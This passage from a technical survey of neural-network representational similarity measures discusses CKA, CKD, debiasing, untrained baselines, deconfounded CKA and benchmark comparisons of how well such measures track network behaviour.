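A researcher who records $N$ features from the second population learns about $p$ only from how many of them follow $\varphi_1$. That number has a binomial distribution, so the average value of any estimator is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $N$. The expression above is not a polynomial in $p$, so no estimator's average can equal it over any range of $p$. The same example rules out an unbiased estimate of the squared Procrustes distance. The proof doesn't directly cover artificial networks where researchers record every unit and sample only the inputs.

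The difficulty comes from dividing by a square root, so Xiong and colleagues drop the division. Their centered kernel distance (CKD) divides each centered similarity table by the number of features and measures how far apart the two tables are. If $\bar k$ and $\bar h$ are the resulting tables for unlimited inputs and features,

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\lVert\bar k\rVert^2+\lVert\bar h\rVert^2-2\langle\bar k,\bar h\rangle.$$

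Each term has an unbiased estimate. The last term uses the numerator of debiased CKA, and the other terms use the self-comparison of Chun and colleagues, which skips pairs of a feature with itself. If activity varies between presentations independently for each neuron, the estimate is unbiased even with one presentation per input. If neurons fluctuate together, an unbiased estimate requires two presentations per input, so that it never multiplies two responses from the same presentation.

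Xiong and colleagues also bound the variance of the estimate. With $M$ inputs and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ features, it is at most a constant times $\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon+\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon=1/M+1/N_X+1/N_Y$. The rate depends on the smallest of $M$, $N_X$ and $N_Y$, not on how complex the inputs are. With 512 features recorded from each system, going from 2,000 to 10,000 inputs lowers $\epsilon$ only from 0.0044 to 0.0040. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to record about as many neurons as they show images.

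CKD lacks some useful properties of CKA. Multiplying all activations by a constant changes it, which Xiong and colleagues acknowledge many researchers will find undesirable. Unlike CKA, it is zero when two systems are identical and has no fixed value when they are unrelated, so even an unbiased CKD doesn't show whether two networks are more alike than they would be by chance. Xiong and colleagues claim only that CKD's errors are easier to predict, not that it is better than other measures.

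### What the corrections do about useless features

The running example shows what debiasing and calibration achieve. All values are for 2,000 inputs, and "PR" is the participation ratio of the original 512 features.

| Comparison | Raw CKA | Debiased CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated layers, PR 512 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated layers, PR 512, separate noise in each | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
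| Same features, PR 512, separate noise in each | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| $X$ with $[X\;Z]$, PR 512 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| $X$ with $[X\;Z]$, PR 20 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| $X$ with $[X\;Z]$, PR 20, noise tripled | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Both corrections remove the false similarity between unrelated layers. For layers that share all their original features, they return roughly the score that unlimited inputs would give, which noise has already lowered. In the third and fourth rows, the corrected scores are therefore further from 1 than the raw scores. Calibration also loses accuracy when participation ratios differ. In the last row, it gives 0.32, while the score with unlimited inputs is 0.37.

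Feature-corrected CKA, by contrast, leaves out the squared covariances that come from pairing features with themselves. Suppose the original features have a participation ratio of 20 and each has variance 1. With many inputs, their squared covariances add up to about 13,107. The correction removes the 512 that comes from self-pairs and keeps 12,595. Independent noise columns add nothing to the remaining sum, however strong they are, because each covaries only with itself. Appending them therefore barely changes the score between this layer and any other network. If the numerator also leaves out units paired with themselves, $X$ and $[X\;Z]$ score about 1 in both of the last two rows.

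This happens because the method treats the recorded features as a sample from an infinite population, where independent noise averages out. The same property may explain a test in which Gröger and colleagues gave two synthetic layers a shared signal. Feature-corrected CKA stayed near its maximum at every width, far above the debiased and calibrated scores. They took this as a failure to correct for width, but the score could also have stayed high because the method discounted the noise.

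The drawback of this correction is that it counts only the variance that different features in a layer share. A useful unit that resembles no other unit in its layer therefore drops out of the self-comparison along with the noise. If all 512 features are uncorrelated, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. But a useless feature copied a thousand times counts in full.

Feature correction can also exaggerate similarity. In the earlier example, a shared brightness unit raised the CKA of two unrelated layers to 0.5. Debiasing and calibration leave that score at about 0.5, since both layers respond to brightness and shuffling breaks the connection. Feature correction raises it to 1.03, above the supposed maximum of 1, because it keeps the brightness units in the numerator but removes them from the denominator.

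CKD uses the same self-comparison, but it has no denominator to cancel a change of scale. Appending 1,000 noise columns to 512 features spreads the same signal over 1,512 features, so the average similarity table shrinks to about a third. The distance between $X$ and $[X\;Z]$ is then 66 percent of the size of $X$'s own table, although the two contain the same information. Adding the noise to two unrelated networks shrinks both tables and reduces the distance between them by two thirds, so the networks can look more similar even though the estimate is unbiased.

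All these methods depend only on activations. If someone set the outgoing weights of a useful unit to zero, so that the network could no longer use it, none of the scores for that layer would change.

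## Separating what training added from what the input and architecture supply

Two networks can have similarity scores far above chance even if neither has learned anything, because an untrained network, with random initial weights, preserves much of the structure of its inputs. If two photographs match almost pixel for pixel, nearly any network will respond to them in nearly the same way, so two networks will both tend to represent these photographs as similar.

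A single linear layer shows how strong this effect can be. Let $U$ hold the centered inputs, one per row, and let the layer compute $UW$, where $W$ contains independent random weights. The layer's similarity table is $UWW^\top U^\top$. With suitably scaled weights, $WW^\top$ is the identity matrix on average, so the table approximates $UU^\top$, the table of the inputs themselves, whatever weights the network happened to draw. With many inputs and $h$ units in each layer, two such layers with separate random weights have a CKA of about

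$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\mathrm{PR}(U)+1\right)/h}.$$

If the inputs have a participation ratio of 20 and each layer has 512 units, the similarity score between the two networks is 0.96. The chance floor at 2,000 inputs is 0.01, so calibrating with shuffled pairings hardly changes the score. The similarity comes from both networks receiving the same inputs.

Nonlinear layers behave similarly. As a random ReLU layer gets wider, its table of similarities between inputs approaches a fixed function of the inputs' lengths and the angles between them. Xiong and colleagues used random networks with one hidden layer as test cases partly because earlier work had studied how such networks approximate fixed similarity functions.

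### Running the untrained baseline

To find out how much of a score comes from training, one can compute the same score for untrained networks:

1. Build each network's architecture again and draw new weights from the distribution that training started from. Repeat this with several random seeds. Kornblith and colleagues used ten networks of each type.
2. Run the same inputs through the untrained networks and record the same layers. Batch normalization rescales activations using averages from training, so a network that has it must first process some data to get averages of its own.
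3. Compute the score between trained networks, between untrained networks, and between trained and untrained ones, with the same correction for chance each time.

The score between untrained networks shows how much similarity the inputs and architecture produce without training. The score between trained and untrained networks shows how much of the original structure remains after training. The second comparison should use an untrained network with a different seed from the trained one, because a trained network may also keep accidental features of its own starting weights.

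Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one doesn't give the amount of learned similarity, because training can replace features as well as add them. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found that untrained networks can have structure in common that trained networks lack, and vice versa. They broke each model's similarity table for 22,248 object images into 50 components and measured how closely each component reappeared in other models, using shuffled rows as the zero point. In the next-to-last layer, 79 untrained architectures scored 0.22 against one another, where 1 would be a perfect match, but close to zero against 162 trained models. The trained models' components scored up to 0.54 against one another.

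*The Platonic Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting image encoders from tampering, reports that trained encoders were 30 to 100 times more similar to one another than randomly initialized ones were. Since CKA cannot exceed 1, the untrained encoders must have had CKA scores of about 0.03 or less. A slight change in a score that small can change the ratio greatly, so the two scores are more informative than their ratio. The result also can't be assumed to hold at other layers, since random networks can score close to 1 near the input.

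### Two early results that seem to conflict

Kornblith and colleagues compared ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with ten trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, and ten untrained networks. They computed CKA between corresponding layers on the test images of both sets. In the early layers, networks trained on different sets were similar to each other and much less similar to untrained networks. The researchers concluded that these shared representations require training.

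In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained on one task resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on a different task. The images covered every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colors. Hermann and Lampinen trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to report one of these properties and ignore the other two. They compared the upper layers using representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each network, they made a table of the correlations between its responses to different images, then they computed the Pearson correlation between the tables of two networks.

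| Networks compared | Mean RSA score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained on shape | 0.624 | 0.615 to 0.632 |
| Both trained on texture | 0.408 | 0.394 to 0.420 |
| Both untrained | 0.619 | 0.542 to 0.702 |

Two untrained networks were thus about as similar as two trained to recognize shapes, and more similar than two trained to recognize textures. The texture networks had still learned something, since a linear classifier could read texture more accurately from their activations than from an untrained network's.

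The conflict most likely arose from how the tasks were related. Hermann and Lampinen found that all three properties were already partly readable from the upper layers of untrained networks, and color was perfectly readable from some of them. Training strengthened the property that the task required and partly suppressed the others. An untrained network therefore lies between networks trained on different properties.

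Suppose shape, texture and color contribute equally strong, unrelated tables to an untrained network, and training makes the table for the required property four times as strong as each of the others. CKA is then 0.82 between a trained and an untrained network and 0.50 between networks trained on different properties. More generally, if the first score is $c$, the second is $(3c^2-1)/2$, which is lower than $c$ whenever $c$ is below 1. In this simplified picture, any amount of specialization produces Hermann and Lampinen's ordering.

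Classifying the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 probably requires many of the same features. Suppose that training on either set adds the same new feature, and that its similarity table is four times as strong as the untrained network's. The trained networks then score 1 with each other and 0.24 with an untrained one. Kornblith and colleagues found the same ordering. As in the previous case, training moves the networks away from their starting point, but here it moves them in the same direction.

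Other differences in design may also have contributed:

- **Layers.** Kornblith and colleagues found similarity across datasets in early layers but not in later ones. Hermann and Lampinen examined only upper layers, where networks with different tasks have more reason to differ.
- **Training data.** Hermann and Lampinen trained on 3,430 synthetic images in this experiment, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training photographs. Less training data may have left more of the initial structure in place.
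- **Starting weights.** Hermann and Lampinen fixed the initial weights across experiments. A trained network may therefore have resembled the untrained one because it started from the same weights, but this would also make networks trained on different tasks more alike.
- **Measure.** The difference between RSA and CKA is a less likely cause. Hermann and Lampinen got similar patterns with CKA, Euclidean distances and rank correlations, although the results they show for CKA and Euclidean distances come from a simpler task with binary inputs.

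Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on images in which shape and texture were correlated. Even when the correlation was fairly strong, RSA scores depended mainly on which property the network had to report, so a modest overlap between tasks may not be enough to reverse their result.

Comparing trained networks with an untrained one can't show whether similarity comes from learning the task or from training of any kind. Morcos and colleagues tested this by training some networks on correct labels and others on random labels, which a network can only memorize. Early layers were equally similar in both groups. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to one another than the memorizing networks were, and the memorizing networks were no more similar to one another than to a network trained on correct labels. Together with Kornblith and colleagues' result,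 this suggests that similarity in early layers depends on training but not on learning the right answers, although the two studies used different measures.

At the output layer, memorizing networks looked highly similar on the images they had memorized, because they all gave the same answers, but not on new images. A random-label baseline therefore needs inputs the networks did not train on.

### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

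Instead of comparing the score with a baseline, one can try to remove the inputs' contribution from it. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, do this in four steps:

1. Compute a similarity table $K_0$ from the raw inputs, such as pixel values, using the same formula as for the networks' tables $K_1$ and $K_2$.
2. Find the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits each network's table. For $K_1$, this is $\alpha_1=\langle K_0,K_1\rangle/\lVert K_0\rVert_F^2$.
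3. Subtract it, leaving $K_1-\alpha_1K_0$, and do the same for $K_2$. The remainders can have negative eigenvalues, which no table of dot products has, so set these to zero.
4. Compute CKA between the remainders.

Corrected RSA applies the same subtraction to tables of squared distances and compares the remainders by rank correlation, which makes the eigenvalue adjustment unnecessary. Both corrected measures are still unaffected by rotations and uniform scaling.

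If one skips the eigenvalue adjustment, the corrected score has the form of a partial correlation. Let $c_{12}$ be the CKA between the networks, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the CKA of each network with the centered inputs. The corrected score is then

$$\frac{c_{12}-c_1c_2}{\sqrt{(1-c_1^2)(1-c_2^2)}}.$$

Cui and colleagues illustrate the problem using 20 CIFAR-10 images and the first layer of ResNet-18. They made two random networks by adding separate Gaussian noise with variance 1 to every weight of a trained one. These networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Correction reversed the order, with the random pair scoring 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

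The value of 0.43 is fragile because it describes a very small remainder. By the formula, a drop from 0.99 to 0.43 implies that each random network has a CKA of about 0.991 with the inputs, so the correction discards about 98 percent of each table's squared size. If the CKA with the inputs were 0.98, the corrected score would be 0.75, and at 0.995 it would be about 0.

The correction also doesn't fully remove chance similarity, which may be substantial with only 20 images. At that sample size, two unrelated layers with a participation ratio of 10 have a chance similarity of 0.33. If the input table is also unrelated to both layers and has the same participation ratio, the correction lowers this only to about 0.25.

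In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly above pairs of random networks. Ordinary CKA distinguished nearly all the trained pairs in the first two of eight blocks of layers, but none in the third and fourth. Corrected CKA distinguished all of them in the first four blocks. Neither version worked in the last four, where the networks may really differ because their tasks involve different classes.

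The improvement from the correction depends on how the random networks are made. When they had very large Gaussian weights, ordinary CKA distinguished an average of 0.24 of the trained pairs and corrected CKA 0.50. In their preprint, Cui and colleagues also tested random networks made by shuffling a trained network's weights within each layer, which preserves the range of weight sizes. Ordinary CKA then distinguished 0.41 of the trained pairs and corrected CKA 0.51, so most of the advantage disappeared.

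The correction matters most when a study compares scores from different datasets. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and compared each version with the original on text in the same language. They expected the model to change more for languages further from English, which made up the largest part of its original training data. The rank correlation with the expected order was −0.23 for CKA and 0.72 for corrected CKA, though with only four languages this result is only suggestive. They expect both versions to support similar conclusions on a single dataset. Some later researchers have still adopted the correction for general use. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) does so, citing the high scores of random networks.

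### What the correction removes by mistake

The correction treats everything that resembles the input table as inherited, even if the network learned it. Suppose brightness dominates the pixels of the cat and truck pictures, so that the brightness table is four times as strong as the animal-versus-vehicle table. Two networks learn to represent brightness, and each also has unrelated activity whose table is 0.3 times as strong as the learned one. Their CKA is 0.92, but their corrected score, computed without the eigenvalue adjustment, is only 0.40. If the networks had instead learned to tell animals from vehicles, with the same amount of unrelated activity, their CKA would again be 0.92 and their corrected score would be 0.91.

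The correction therefore gives more weight to learned features that are barely noticeable in the raw input. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that in some neuroscience applications, researchers also want to measure the similarity of the inputs, so it should stay in the score.

Subtracting the pixel table can also remove too little. A convolutional network pools nearby pixels and responds to local patterns even before training, so its architecture creates similarities that the pixel table doesn't contain. Cui and colleagues found that adding powers of the input similarities improved the fit little, but such terms can't represent structure that depends on where pixels are in the image. Subtracting an untrained network's table instead would also remove any learned feature that resembles it. Cui and colleagues tried subtracting the previous layer's table and distinguished more trained pairs in deep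 blocks, but the score then no longer reflects what earlier layers computed.

### Input directions that a network keeps without needing them

Training does not necessarily remove the irrelevant structure that an untrained network passes on. Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution for their two-layer linear networks, which compute $W_2W_1x$ from an input $x$. All four have the lowest possible training error, but they differ in how much irrelevant structure can remain. $X$ is the matrix of training inputs.

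| Solution type | Additional condition | Can the hidden layer keep irrelevant directions that occur in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solution | None | Yes |
| Least-squares solution | Smallest $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$ | Yes |
| Minimum representation-norm solution | Smallest $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | No |
| Minimum weight-norm solution | Smallest $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | No |

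Braun and colleagues call the first two types task-agnostic because their similarity tables depend on which weights the network happens to have. A least-squares solution constrains only the combined effect of the two layers, so the first layer's representation can vary. The two minimum-norm types are task-specific because the training data fully determine their similarity tables. These two tables generally differ, but they are the same if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

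Features that a network keeps but does not use can raise its similarity score. Suppose one linear network detects whether a picture shows an animal and another detects whether it is bright. If both hidden layers keep both features at equal strength, CKA is 1 and each layer predicts the other perfectly, although the two outputs are uncorrelated. If each layer keeps only the feature it needs, CKA is 0 and neither layer linearly predicts the other.

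Now suppose both networks output the animal in the image, but only one network's layer also represents brightness. CKA between the two layers is 0.71. A regression from the layer with both features to the layer with one scores 1, while the reverse scores 0.50. Although these networks compute the same function, their CKA is lower than that of the earlier pair, which computed different functions but kept both features.

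Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They generated random regression tasks with six input dimensions and two outputs, and varied the weights at random among solutions of a given type. They then compared hidden layers between networks that computed the same function, and between networks that computed different functions. The type of solution affected linear predictivity more than the function did. When the functions differed, least-squares solutions were the best predictors and minimum weight-norm solutions the worst. When the function was the same, the lowest scores came from predicting a task-agnostic layer from a task-specific one.

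Part of this result comes from the small number of training examples. Each task had only four, so a hidden layer that kept all the input directions could have as many independent features as there were examples, and a regression from such a layer can fit any target on those examples. The effect would remain with more examples. Every hidden feature in a linear network is a weighted sum of the input features, so a layer that keeps every input direction can predict any other linear network's hidden layer, even on new data. An untrained linear layer with random weights usually keeps every direction if it is at least as wide as the input. Researchers who use linear predictivity should therefore include an untrained network as a predictor.

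RSA was unstable for a different reason. Whenever a comparison included a task-agnostic solution, the score fluctuated as the weights changed, even though neither network's function did. The score stayed constant between task-specific solutions, but it was below 1 between the two minimum-norm types even when they computed the same function. An RSA score can thus reflect the type of solution as much as the task.

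### Why training may or may not remove them

Braun and colleagues describe which solutions exist, without assuming a particular training method. In gradient descent, the update to $W_1$ is $W_2^\top$ multiplied by an error term, so with ten outputs, each step can change $W_1$ along at most ten directions of the hidden layer. The random starting weights keep their components in directions that $W_2$ never uses, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them. These components are smaller when the starting weights are small, and Braun and colleagues obtained task-specific representations in nonlinear networks by starting this way.

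They also found that smaller representations, which drop irrelevant directions, make a network more robust to noise in its weights. Dropping these directions isn't necessary for lower error on new data or for robustness to input noise, which in linear networks depends only on the combined map $W_2W_1$. But if the weights are noisy, an irrelevant hidden feature with an outgoing weight of zero affects the output as soon as that weight fluctuates, and the error grows with the feature's activity. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra loss is proportional to $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ plus a constant, so minimum representation-norm solutions are the most robust to weight noise.

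Braun and colleagues took ReLU networks that classified handwritten digits and added hidden units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. These units are much like the useless coordinates in Bansal and colleagues' thought experiment. They did not make the networks more sensitive to noisy images, but test error rose faster than in the original networks when noise affected the weights.

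## Testing a measure before trusting it

The formulas for added features assume Gaussian activations and independent inputs, but real layers often have neither. Researchers can check how a measure behaves on their own data by adding irrelevant columns to a stored activation matrix and recomputing the score, without running the network again.

### A test with appended features

1. Take the representation matrix $X$ for as many inputs as possible. Compute its total variance, the variance along its leading direction and its participation ratio.
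2. Draw Gaussian noise columns $Z$ with the variance of the average feature and compute the score between $X$ and $[X\;Z]$. Start with an eighth as many columns as $X$ has features and keep doubling until there are twice as many.
3. Repeat with columns that have the variance of the leading direction, starting with a single column.
4. Add noise to both sides. Give $X$ and a second network's layer $Y$ separate noise columns, then do the same after shuffling the rows of $Y$. The shuffled pair shows how far the chance floor moves.
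5. Replace the Gaussian columns with real features whose rows have been shuffled. Shuffling each feature separately keeps its zeros and extreme values. Applying one shuffle to a whole block of features also keeps the correlations among them.
6. Repeat the test on random subsets of, say, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 inputs. Fit any regression on one part of each subset and score it on the rest.
7. Plot the scores beside the predicted curve. If the added columns have covariance eigenvalues $\mu_j$ and the original layer has $\lambda_i$, CKA with many inputs should be

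$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sum\mu_j^2/\sum\lambda_i^2}}.$$

Mean CCA should stay at 1 with noise on one side and fall to $d/(d+m)$ with separate noise on both.

The table gives the predicted CKA for two layers, each with 512 features of variance 1. One spreads its variance evenly, and the other has 20 equally strong directions.

| Columns added to one side | CKA, PR 512 | CKA, PR 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 noise columns of average variance | 0.71 | 0.98 |
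| 1 noise column with the leading variance | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| 20 noise columns with the leading variance | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| All 512 original features, each shuffled separately | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| All 512 original features, shuffled together | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The last row is a convenient check on the code. A block shuffled as a whole has the same eigenvalues as the layer, so the predicted score is $1/\sqrt{2}$ for every layer. If the measured score stays much higher even with many inputs, the program may have skipped centering. ReLU activations have positive means, which add a large constant to both similarity tables. If the score differs from the prediction only with few inputs, a handful of very active inputs may dominate the tables, or the rows may not be independent.

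*Geometric Stability* reports a similar sweep, but it adds noise to a representation's existing low-variance directions instead of adding new columns. CKA stayed above 0.99 at a noise scale of 0.05, dropped below 0.95 at 0.20, and approached zero at scales of 1 and above. CKA should fall this abruptly if it depends on the fourth power of the noise scale. If CKA were exactly 0.95 at a scale of 0.20, the formula would give about 0.12 at a scale of 1.

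Varying the number of inputs can rule out a measure. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* leaves SVCCA and PWCCA out of its comparison of brain scans because the large number of measurement points per picture inflated both scores. Procrustes distance also depends on the number of features. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues includes a simulation with 1,000 inputs in which the distance between a matrix and a row-shuffled copy grew until there were as many features as inputs, then leveled off.

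Several patterns are common enough to list.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| CKA falls as one side gains columns, but held-out prediction of the clean layer from the padded one stays at 1 | The original features are intact, and the added variance dilutes the geometry |
| Held-out prediction from the padded side also falls | The regression has fewer inputs than features, or its ridge penalty is too strong |
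| Scores for shuffled pairs rise with more columns and fall with more inputs | The chance floor is moving, so the score needs correcting |
| Adding separate noise to two real networks raises their score | Chance similarity outweighs dilution |
| CKA ignores many average columns but drops after one strong column | A few directions determine the score, and weak but useful features may not count |
| SVCCA drops suddenly at a certain number of columns | The variance cutoff has begun to discard original directions |
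| CKA is almost 1, but held-out prediction is poor | The regression is overfitting, or missing centering or chance has inflated CKA |

The last row relies on Yamins and Nayebi's proof that a raw linear CKA close enough to 1 guarantees good ridge prediction. They also used networks with mismatched copies of features to show that ridge prediction can be good without such a high CKA, so the pattern in the top row doesn't contradict their proof.

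### Whether a measure notices changes that matter

Appending useless columns can't show whether a measure reacts to changes that matter. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). They tested CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance after centering the representation matrices and scaling them to the same norm.

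An initial check of specificity compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. PWCCA rated the two models' seventh layers as further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network, even though the models' predictions were highly correlated. Changing the seed thus affected PWCCA more than changing the depth did. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than layer 7 was to layers 4 or 10 of the same network. Procrustes could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

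To check sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from a BERT layer, starting with the smallest. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the components that were left. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between layers of models trained from different random seeds. With the last layer intact, the probe was 80 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

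| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55 percent | 75 percent |
| Procrustes distance | about 85 percent | 70 percent |
| CKA | 97 percent | 63 percent |

Ding and colleagues summarize this by saying that CKA misses changes outside the top 10 principal components. In the last layer the limit was a little higher, since deleting 97 percent of 768 components leaves about 23. The definition of CKA explains the result. If only the top $k$ components remain, CKA with the original layer is

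$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}.$$

If a representation has 768 principal components with variances proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, the CKA between the full representation and a copy that keeps only the top ten components is 0.998. The cosine form of Procrustes gives a lower similarity of 0.89 because it uses the variances themselves, while CKA uses their squares, which gives the largest components more weight.

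These checks rest on intuition about which networks ought to be similar, so Ding and colleagues also built benchmarks based on measured performance. Each benchmark is a set of representations, each with a score for what it can do, such as probe accuracy. They took the highest-scoring representation as the reference, computed every other representation's distance from it, and tested whether larger distances went with larger differences in score. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

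| What varies | Functional score | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, BERT | Probe for whether a sentence answers a question | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer, BERT | Probe for film-review sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT | Probe for film-review sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Accuracy on sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
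| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Accuracy on sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed and layer, ResNet-14 | Probe for CIFAR-100 classes | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Seed and layer, ResNet-14 | Probe for house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Seed, ResNet-14 | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

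PWCCA has no results for images because those layers had more features than inputs. Procrustes came first in only two of the nine rows, but it was never more than about 0.05 behind the best measure, while CKA and PWCCA each trailed by more than 0.10 in at least one row. Its overall lead is small. It averaged 0.58 across the language tasks, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, and CKA was slightly ahead across the image tasks.

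The fourth row also undermines the initial specificity check. The fine-tuned models performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. So some of the differences PWCCA detects between seeds reflect real differences in behavior, which a perfectly specific measure would have missed.

These tests show whether a measure detects the loss of weak but useful directions, but none of them adds features. Procrustes detects the loss sooner than CKA, which is consistent with what Cloos and colleagues found. In layers with a few dominant directions, the same sensitivity makes Procrustes more vulnerable to appended noise. Good results on Ding and colleagues' benchmarks are therefore no reason to trust Procrustes when layers may contain many useless units. The benchmarks could be extended with padded copies of the reference.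 A padded copy allows the same readouts as the original, so any measured distance between the two would count against the measure.

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes two other experiments, which remove features. Hayne and colleagues deleted units from image classifiers and found that Procrustes and CKA tracked the change in function better than CCA measures did. Shahbazi and colleagues sampled between 10 and 50 dimensions from neuroscience data and compared each sample with the full recording. CKA and RSA scores both fell with the smallest samples, but CKA fell less. This reverses the appended-feature test, except that the removed dimensions may have carried useful information. The noise-column simulation of Morcos and colleagues is still the closest published test to the procedure above, though it used only weak noise.

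### Moving a few inputs

A single irrelevant direction can be enough to ruin a CKA score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copied a representation and shifted some of its inputs by a distance $c$ in one direction $v$, leaving the others in place. If a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs stays put and $\bar x_S$ is their mean activation, then as $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

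$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar x_S\rVert^2}{T}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)},$$

where $T$ is the total variance of $X$.

The shift adds one feature along $v$ that indicates only whether an input moved. When $c$ is large, this feature supplies nearly all the variance, so CKA in effect compares $X$ with a yes-or-no label. As $c$ grows, CKA approaches a limit that is low unless the label matches a high-variance direction of $X$. As Davari and colleagues point out, the next layer can ignore the shift if its weights are perpendicular to $v$. Their manipulation is therefore a special case of adding a useless feature, with all the added variance in a single direction.

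One artificial example used 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube and another 10,000 from a second cube beside it. Moving the second cube in a random direction kept the arrangement of points within each cube and left the cubes separate, but CKA between the original and moved points fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 as the distance moved increases. CKA with a Gaussian kernel also fell below 0.2, except when the kernel was so narrow that it compared only close neighbors.

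Davari and colleagues then took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images from a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier separated the ten classes with about 91 percent accuracy. They moved the activations for a subset of the images in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations dropped quickly to 0, while a single classifier still labeled both sets with more than 90 percent accuracy.

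Moving one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA, but only when the shift was much larger. In a layer with a participation ratio of 20, halving CKA requires moving the image about 62 times the typical length of an activation vector, compared with 1.2 times that length when a random half of the images are moved. A single outlier is a concern mainly in networks that produce extreme activations. Such networks do occur. Davari and colleagues cite a study in which a few dominant inputs caused the high CKA between later layers of very wide and deep networks. To check for this, one can remove the inputs with the longest activation vectors and recompute the score.

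The same shift barely affects CCA or regression. It leaves every direction of $X$ perpendicular to $v$ unchanged, so at least 511 of the 512 canonical correlations remain at 1. A regression from the shifted copy recovers all of $X$ except, at worst, the part along $v$.

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce chosen CKA scores while keeping their outputs the same. They made the first and last layers of an image classifier highly similar with only a slight loss in accuracy, and gave wide networks nearly the same pattern of scores between layers as a narrow one. In one modified network, they found that training had shifted the representations of a group of images from a single class, much as in the theorem, although the training objective did not require this. These experiments show that CKA can change greatly while a network's behavior changes little, but not how often this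 happens in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues note that many applications may never encounter such shifts. They urge the most caution with models whose training is unknown, such as many downloaded from the internet.

### The ReSi benchmark

Both studies covered few measures. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) compared 24 measures in *ReSi*, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. They determined the correct answer in two ways.

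Grounding by prediction checks a similarity measure against the networks' behavior. Ten networks that differ only in their seed give 45 pairs, and a good measure should give lower similarity scores to pairs with larger differences in accuracy. A related test compares the networks' outputs on individual inputs instead of their accuracy, since two networks can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

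In grounding by design, researchers train groups of networks under different conditions, and a good measure should give higher similarity scores within a group than between groups. The groups differ in how many training labels are random, how reliable an artificial shortcut is, or how heavily the training data is altered to make networks robust. In a further test, the measure should score nearby layers of a network as more similar than distant ones.

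The table shows where selected measures placed among the 24, ordered by median rank across all tests. Distance correlation resembles CKA but starts from distances between inputs instead of dot products. Jaccard similarity is another measure of nearest-neighbor overlap.

| Measure | Text | Images | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Procrustes, scaled to equal norm | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| SVCCA | 8 | 22 | 19 |
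| PWCCA | 17 | 16 | 22 |
| RSA | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| Linear regression | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Distance correlation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Jaccard similarity | 12 | 1 | 7 |

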